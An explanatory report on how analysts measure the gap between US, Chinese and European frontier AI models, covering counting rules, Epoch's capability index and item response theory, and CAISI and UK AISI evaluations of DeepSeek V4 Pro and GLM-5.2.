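# How far apart are US, Chinese and EU frontier AI? Estimates from released models and computing power

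## What is compared, and what it means to be "months behind"

Most of the world's strongest AI models come from companies in the United States and China. The European Union has a few developers, such as the French company Mistral AI. Officials, investors and journalists often ask how far apart the three are, and they are usually told that Chinese AI is some number of months behind American AI. Analysts infer that number from tests of released models or from estimates of computing power, and it depends on which models they count, which country they credit and how they read a chart.

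The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and estimates of the gap are used in the debate over whether it should. After a new US rule opened sales of one such chip, Nvidia's H200, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI and that the rule would significantly boost it. The blogger scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that AI able to do months of a skilled programmer's work would give the country that controlled it a large advantage, so it matters how long the other country would need to build the same thing. scaling01 leaves Europe out because it has the money and the talent but, in the blogger's view, has shown no real interest in competing. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, also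 puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

### Models, tests and chips

A model is a program that has learned from data how to produce text, code or images. The frontier is the highest capability that any available model has reached at a given date, and the "US frontier" or "Chinese frontier" is the best model from that country. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Epoch AI's database of models instead defines a "frontier model" as one that ranked near the top, when it came out, by the computing power used to train it. The overview of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) sets the cutoff at the top ten, while the guide to the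 database's fields sets it at the top five. Such a model can still do worse on tests than one trained with less computing power.

Developers and outside testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Results can differ a lot from one benchmark to the next, so any estimate of how many months behind a model is applies only to the test or mix of tests used. For example, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, scaling01 found that it matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that runs AI chips, but was behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

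The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. (Open source is a stricter label that also covers things like the code and training data.) Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access online. At the end of 2025, as Epoch AI noted, nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the frontier American models were closed, so a chart comparing China with the United States looked much like one comparing open models with closed ones.

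Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). Where developers do not publish it, analysts estimate it. Epoch's field guide shows two ways to do this for Llama 2 70B, which the American company Meta released in 2023. The first multiplies the model's 70 billion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) by the 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of its training text, and then by six operations per parameter per token, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second multiplies 1.72 million hours of chip time by 312 trillion operations a second, with 40% of that speed going to useful work, which gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The results agree to within 10%, but both methods need figures that companies often keep secret. Epoch's guide gives a training-compute entry for only 38% of the 3,731 models in the database.

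An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of chip capacity, not of work already done. It is based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them would be misleading, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch warns that real performance can differ from these on-paper specifications.

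### Which bloc a model belongs to

The simplest rule assigns a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Epoch's database records the country or countries associated with the organisation that made the model, and has a "Multinational" label available for organisations tied to several. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025), which draws on Epoch's data, uses a slightly different rule, assigning each system to the place where its authors' main organisation is located. This is closer to assigning it to the place where people did the work, though for most companies both rules give the same country.

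Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it began in London and belongs to an American company. In a table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI listed its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Epoch's May 2026 table lists them under the United States alone, though older models such as Gopher and Chinchilla, from when the laboratory was called DeepMind, remain under the United Kingdom.

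The choice of which country to credit for a model can move the frontier. In the December 2025 table, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, about 154 points, and the best model from any other American developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had about 152. Crediting Google DeepMind to Britain alone would have lowered the American frontier by about two points and put a British model in first place. The EU's position would not have changed, because Britain is not in the EU, but a chart labelled "Europe" that included Britain would have shown Europe in the lead.

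Analysts who count computing power usually go by who owns the chips, which can give yet another answer. Epoch AI's ownership estimates use "China" to mean companies based in the People's Republic, not the Chinese government, and credit rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore own very little computing power, since they rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers a separate estimate of how much each developer uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can reach many of these machines remotely, so the host country need not be the user's. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model on chips located in a third country and rented from an American company, the model is Chinese by headquarters, the chips are American by ownership, and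 the machine is in neither country.

### Points and months

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on a given date, in points or per cent. A lag is the time between one bloc reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the score gap is a vertical distance and the lag is a horizontal one. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* measures the lag as the horizontal distance between two curves, which show the best scores so far for closed and open-weight models.

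"Months behind" normally refers to the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, so it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and methods.

Even the backward-looking lag takes some judgement to interpret, because companies release models every few weeks or months and the follower's score rarely matches any of the leader's exactly. Here is an invented example with five models.

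| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | January, year 1 | 100 |
| Leader 2 | November, year 1 | 110 |
| Follower 1 | February, year 2 | 105 |
| Leader 3 | September, year 2 | 120 |
| Follower 2 | December, year 2 | 115 |

The follower reaches 115 in December of year 2, but no leader model ever scored 115. scaling01 describes three ways to estimate how far behind the follower is at that point.

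An analyst can count from the leader model that scores just below Follower 2, which is Leader 2, and get a lag of 13 months. This is an overestimate, since Leader 2 was not yet as good as Follower 2. Counting from the leader model that scores just above, Leader 3, gives 3 months. That is exactly right for products on sale, but it is an underestimate if the leader's engineers had passed a score of 115 some time before they had a model ready to release. The analyst can also fit a trend line to each bloc's models and measure the time between the lines. The leader gains 10 points every 10 months, so its line crosses 115 in April of year 2, and the lag is 8 months.

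Three months, eight months and thirteen months all come from the same five models.

scaling01 prefers the trend lines, because they favour neither side and make it possible to see whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The drawbacks are that the answer depends on the kind of curve the analyst fits, and that a line through past models will hide a sudden break from the trend. The fitted lag need not even fall between the other two readings. For Kimi-K3, on the index scaling01 trusts most, it came out longer than both.

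Epoch compares American and Chinese models using a version of the nearest-above reading, calculated for every day. It takes the best Chinese score on that day and counts back to the last time the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. In the invented case, this daily lag is 3 months when Follower 1 comes out in February, rises to 13 months by December because the follower releases nothing new, and drops back to 3 months on the day Follower 2 comes out. The average over the ten months is 8 months, the same as the trend-line figure. So an estimate made on the day of a big release by the follower understates its average lag, and one made the day before overstates it.

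The forward-looking lag is also ambiguous, because it can be counted from today or from the leading model's release date. If the follower keeps gaining a point a month, it will reach Leader 3's 120 points in May of year 3, which is 5 months from now but 8 months after Leader 3 came out. The forward-looking figures from scaling01 count from the release date. If the follower's pace halves, the 5 months become 10, but the backward-looking lag doesn't change because it measures what has already happened.

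Now suppose the leader doubles its pace to two points a month and the follower still reaches each score 8 months after the leader. The lag stays at 8 months, but the gap in scores grows from 8 points to 16 over the next 8 months. If the gap had instead stayed at 8 points while both blocs moved at the faster pace, the lag would have shrunk to 4 months.

A speed-up like this has taken place. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from exam design. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, and the frontier gains about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after. The size of the change is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times), but Epoch AI found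 a similar recent pace, 14 points a year, when it started from September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared. At the best-fit rates, a constant six-month lag would have meant a gap of about 4 points in 2023 and nearly 8 in 2025.

Analysts use two kinds of evidence to replace the invented numbers with real ones. Tests of released models produce scores, which can be combined with release dates to estimate lags. Counts of computing power cover the chips each bloc controls and the compute its developers have used for training. These counts give a ratio between blocs at one date, and converting that ratio into months requires a further assumption about how much capability extra computing power adds.

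## Lags measured by pooling many benchmarks

A lag can be measured on a single benchmark, by comparing when each country's models first reached a given score, but only for a year or two. A new benchmark may be so hard that every model scores close to zero, and a few rounds of releases later the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate like this within one to three years.

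A benchmark hides real differences between models that score near the bottom or top of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A follower that scores 98% on a test that has become too easy therefore seems to have caught up, even if the leader is more capable by then. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common.

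Ho and colleagues deal with both problems by placing all models and benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on their method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and supplied two of its five authors, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

### From test scores to one scale

The method is a form of item response theory, which can compare students who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues give each AI model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score they expect is

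score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score rises almost linearly with ability around that point and flattens out near 0% and 100%, so the formula accounts for the floor and the ceiling. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

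Solving the formula for ability gives *C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*, where *s* is the score. In an invented example, two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

- Model A scores 73% on the easy test, so its ability is 1.0.
- Model B scores 95% on the easy test, so its ability is 2.9. It also scores 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty at 3.9.
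- Model C has taken only the hard test and scores 50%, so its ability is 3.9 too.

A and C never took the same test, but B took both, which is enough to place C 2.9 units above A. The formula also estimates the missing scores as 5% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one. On the easy test alone, C would have looked only three percentage points better than B.

An error in one model's score also shifts the estimates for models linked through it. If B had scored 93% on the easy test instead of 95%, its estimated ability would be 2.6, and C's would drop to 3.6 even though C's own result hadn't changed. When the tests have many models in common, such errors partly cancel.

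For the real fit, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation does not use dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds Bayesian modelling, which handles uncertainty more directly.

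The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because the scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves *C* − *D*, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130, just as 30°C is not 50% hotter than 20°C.

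In the paper's units, those two models score about 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals roughly 24 index points. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI later measured on the index.

To see what the units mean in practice, they compared their ability scores with "time horizons", which measure the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. The two are closely correlated (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). By their fitted curve, a model 8 points ahead of another can handle tasks about three and a half times as long.

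Epoch AI calculates confidence intervals by resampling the data. It draws a new set of scores at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the index, and repeats this many times. The spread of a model's results across these refits gives its interval. The two anchor models usually have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

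### The American lead since 2023

On this index, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The average is taken over days, using the daily count described in the previous section. Epoch AI included only models that set a national record when they came out. It excluded the first such model from each country (Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B) because they were probably behind the true frontier.

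The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model matched it until May 2024, the month DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2. OpenAI's American rivals were also slow to beat GPT-4, which topped the index for about a year. Epoch AI puts the next-longest lead, held by o1, at a little over three months.

The four-month minimum is harder to reproduce. Epoch AI says it measures the lag from when an American model pulled clearly ahead of the best Chinese score. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 when it came out in January 2025. An Epoch AI table that gives R1 the same score lists o1 at 142.3. Since o1 had come out only a month before R1, the rule should give a lag of one month. But R1 came out four months after o1-mini, the last leading American model it had matched. The published range therefore seems to count from the release of the matched model, which makes lags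 longer.

### Working out a lag from the table

Three models from Epoch AI's table of December 2025 show how a lag comes about.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI (US) | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

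The best American model before o3, a preview of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 144.0, which both Chinese models beat. o3 was the first American model to score more than one point above either of them, so both lags count from 16 April. That makes 100 days, or about three months, for Qwen3 and 229 days, or seven and a half months, for DeepSeek-V3.2. (Counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead adds less than a month to each.)

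DeepSeek-V3.2 came out four months after Qwen3 and scored slightly lower, so it did not advance the Chinese frontier. By the end of the year, no Chinese model had matched o3, and the lag had grown to eight and a half months.

The confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2's score is about 6 points wide. At 14 points a year, that is a little over five months of progress at the frontier, nearly as large as the lag itself. Actual releases give a similar spread, since the model would have been 5.7 months behind at the top of the interval and 11.5 months behind at the bottom.

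Scores also change when Epoch AI revises its index. The version of 1 September 2026 puts DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 and o3 at 147.1. Because models within a point of each other count as equal, the lag is now measured from o3-pro, released in June 2025, instead of from o3, and the lag at release falls from 7.5 months to 5.7. But o3-pro is ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 1.04 points. If it had been ahead by 0.99, the lag would have been measured from GPT-5 and would have been under four months.

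### The lag in 2026

The table below extends the comparison using the September 2026 scores and lists the Chinese releases that shortened the lag that year. The shorter figure counts from the first American leader that was more than a point ahead of the Chinese model, and the longer one from the last American leader that the Chinese model matched.

| Chinese model | Release (2026) | ECI | Last US leader matched | First US leader ahead | Lag at release (months) |
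|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | o3-pro (June 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7–7.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 4.4–5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4–5.3 |

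The daily lag from 1 January to 1 September averaged 6.0 months on the shorter count and 7.3 on the longer one. Both are close to the seven-month lag of 2023–2025, but the score gap narrowed from 8.6 points at the start of the year to 5.2 on 1 September, mostly because of Kimi K3. These figures end before the American releases of that autumn.

### Open-weight against closed models

Epoch AI also publishes a lag between open-weight and closed models, which readers often mistake for the lag between Chinese and US models. In October 2025, it put open-weight models three months behind on average (3.5 in the method note, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. Both figures are well below the seven-month lag for Chinese models, even though the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

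Part of the reason is that the two lags are measured with different models. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that the October analysis rated on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. The gap between open and closed models disappeared for a few weeks, but the Chinese lag was unaffected because Meta is American. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed, so it can narrow the Chinese lag but not the open-model lag.

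The rule for what counts as a match matters more. The US-China comparison uses the one-point rule, while the 2026 open-weight comparison uses a statistical test in which an open model has caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index. This test favors the follower, and more so when the scores are noisier. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the open-weight lag rose from four months to six. On the September scores, the one-point rule gives a US-China lag of about six months for the same period. So for early 2026, most of the difference between the two lags seems to come from the matching rule.

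The October 2025 figure also uses a different average, taken over score levels instead of days. In the previous section's invented example, the follower reached scores of 101 to 105 three months after the leader, 106 to 110 thirteen months after, and 111 to 115 three months after. The average lag is 6.3 months over scores and 8 months over days, because averaging over days gives more weight to long waits. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, and four months is also within the earlier interval.

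### GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI and scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI report for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That figure, widely repeated in late 2026, appears to come from Barry's result, which covers only cybersecurity and does not establish a lag in general ability.

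The Cyber ECI is one of several versions of the index that each cover a single field, and it includes cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that all of these versions are scaled to the level of the general index. A model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because of this scaling, the scores cannot be used to tell whether maths is improving faster than programming. The scaling does not affect the lag in months, because it does not change which model scored higher or when each model came out.

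### How well the assumptions hold

The index treats a model's ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede is not strictly accurate. That number predicted actual scores with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. If Chinese developers also specialise, the measured lag will depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains.

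Ho and colleagues also had only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a general score, so a new release can be absent from the comparison for months. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the open-closed gap probably looked too large for this reason, and that the comparison was using DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 in place of newer models. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had been out since July but had no score yet. It later scored 3.5 points above R1. This had little effect on the US-China lag, because the American models that had passed those two levels came out within weeks of each other.

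The speed-up described in the previous section also complicates converting points into months, which requires assuming a rate of progress, unlike reading lags from release dates. The rate of 14 points a year applies only to reasoning models, and Epoch AI finds 6 a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. An 8-point gap is 16 months of progress at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. The average lag "since 2023" mixes the two periods, and the 14-month maximum dates from when the frontier was barely advancing, so that maximum is a poor guide to how far behind a Chinese model might fall today.

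The most serious doubt is that developers can train on the questions in public benchmarks or on very similar ones. The index includes some private tests, such as a version of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and that its lag may therefore be too short. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. That difference is larger than any produced by the choice of counting rule for 2026. It is one reason to look at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which applies a variant of the same method to tests that include unpublished questions.

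## Government tests that use unpublished questions

A model can do well on a test because it has already seen the questions, a problem testers call contamination. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes public test questions and their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. On an equally hard held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public, it would score 60%.

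CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese and American models on both published and unpublished questions. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Its September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

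In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2 Thinking and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on SMT 2025, a set of high-school competition maths problems, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI did not convert either set of results into a gap in months.

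### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in late April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it within days and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

The test suite had nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain counted for a fifth of the result, split equally among its benchmarks. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it could not drop a test because V4 Pro had done well on it.

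Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. One was CAISI's PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the questions.

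CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A badly configured model can score below its ability, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In three of the benchmarks the model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and trying again. Every model got the same agent software and the same budget, which was one million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and the cybersecurity test and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each distinct input token counts as 0.23, plus 0.02 each time the agent reads it, and the agent rereads earlier text at every step. For example, if an agent writes 200,000 tokens and receives 500,000 distinct input tokens, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million, the run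 uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens, which is within the larger budget.

### What a 460-point gap means

To combine the results, CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's formula gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. CAISI's gives each individual question a difficulty and has no slopes:

chance of success = σ(*θ* − *δ*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model, because each question has only one number attached to it. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts scores well.

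CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). GPT-5.5, the best American model in the report's table, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

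If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should manage 99%, so the same 460 points amount to only nine percentage points.

Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to odds 11 to 18 times as high.

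GPT-5.5 got every question right on one of the maths tests, so its odds there have no upper limit. On the other eight benchmarks, the largest difference in odds is about fivefold, on the cybersecurity test, where the two models scored 71% and 32%. One reason these differences are smaller than 14-fold is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. For example, if a test had two questions and V4 Pro solved one 90% of the time and the other 2% of the time, GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds, would solve them 99% and 22% of the time. The average scores would be 46% and 61%, which looks like a much smaller lead. The 14-fold figure therefore applies to a single question and cannot be checked against a benchmark's overall percentages.

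### Two months behind, or eight

The scores, sorted by the size of GPT-5.5's lead, show that its advantage varies by kind of question, although the one-parameter model assumes it is the same for every kind.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
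| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

V4 Pro is nearly level in mathematics and beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests, but these tests are now too easy to show much difference between top models. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so a three-point lead amounts to one problem, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them.

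Nearly all of the gap comes from the tests in the top three rows, which together make up half the weight. The cybersecurity and abstract reasoning tests each count for a fifth because each is the only test in its domain, and PortBench counts for a tenth. If all nine benchmarks had counted equally, these three would have made up a third of the weight, and the lag would probably have been shorter.

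V4 Pro looks better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI calculated that, on those benchmarks, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek's technical report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, puts V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and so "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind. *DeepSeek V4*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the gap as feeling larger. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore closer to DeepSeek's stated estimate than to the two months that CAISI calculated from DeepSeek's data.

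Selective reporting can explain much of the difference. DeepSeek's report omits the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst in CAISI's evaluation. A developer that publishes results only from tests on which its model does well will seem closer to the frontier, even if every published score is accurate and no test questions were in the model's training data. CAISI's presentation is also selective. The chart it sets beside DeepSeek's results includes only the tests on which V4 Pro lags, although the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

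Contamination is harder to establish. V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. Both test software engineering, so the difference could be explained by V4 Pro having trained on the public questions or on many like them. But PortBench may also be harder in a way that suits the American models, and the largest gap of all is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI lists as public. To isolate contamination, a tester would need public and private versions of the same test, equal in difficulty.

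Another weakness of the cybersecurity score is that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to estimate the other results. These estimates account for how hard the chosen challenges were but add no new evidence, so a fifth of V4 Pro's overall rating depends on a partial run.

### Whether to trust the tester

CAISI is part of the US government, so it belongs to one side of the rivalry it measures. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the September 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's stated duties include representing US interests abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a news report on the V4 Pro evaluation, says the centre probably has its own political agenda.

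Some of CAISI's findings do not fit a simple bias toward American models. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Fixing the suite in advance also limits CAISI's ability to steer a result, although the choice of suite could itself be biased.

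The private tests are a more serious problem because outsiders cannot rerun them. If PortBench favoured the way American models write code, outsiders could not tell. When CAISI published the V4 Pro results, it promised a fuller description of the test. Until researchers can examine it, the best support for PortBench is that ARC-AGI-2, which a separate foundation wrote, shows a gap of almost the same size.

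CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so their developers never receive the private questions. It tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so the questions leave its servers. This would distort the comparison only if the companies kept the questions and trained on them.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time and similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a lag of four months.

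Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for programming, but found that it scored only 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 60%. The two models were much closer on the public SWE-Bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. V4 Pro, from a different Chinese company, showed the same pattern.

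The estimated Chinese lag fell from eight months to six between the two reports, which were less than two months apart, but CAISI had also changed the test suite. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, along with the abstract reasoning domain, and added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two points of each other on each of the seven tests outside cybersecurity that both took, and V4 Pro is slightly ahead on PortBench. Most of the apparent gain must therefore come from GLM-5.2's better cybersecurity results, the new mix of tests, or both.

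Test conditions also affected the scores. For the maths benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off to measure their full ability, since a model gets no credit for a task it refuses. Ordinary customers have those safeguards turned on, so the cybersecurity scores reflect more capability than most people can access.

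### The British cybersecurity study

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its own cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI measures the lag partly so that defenders know how long they have before anyone can download a model that does what only closed models can do now.

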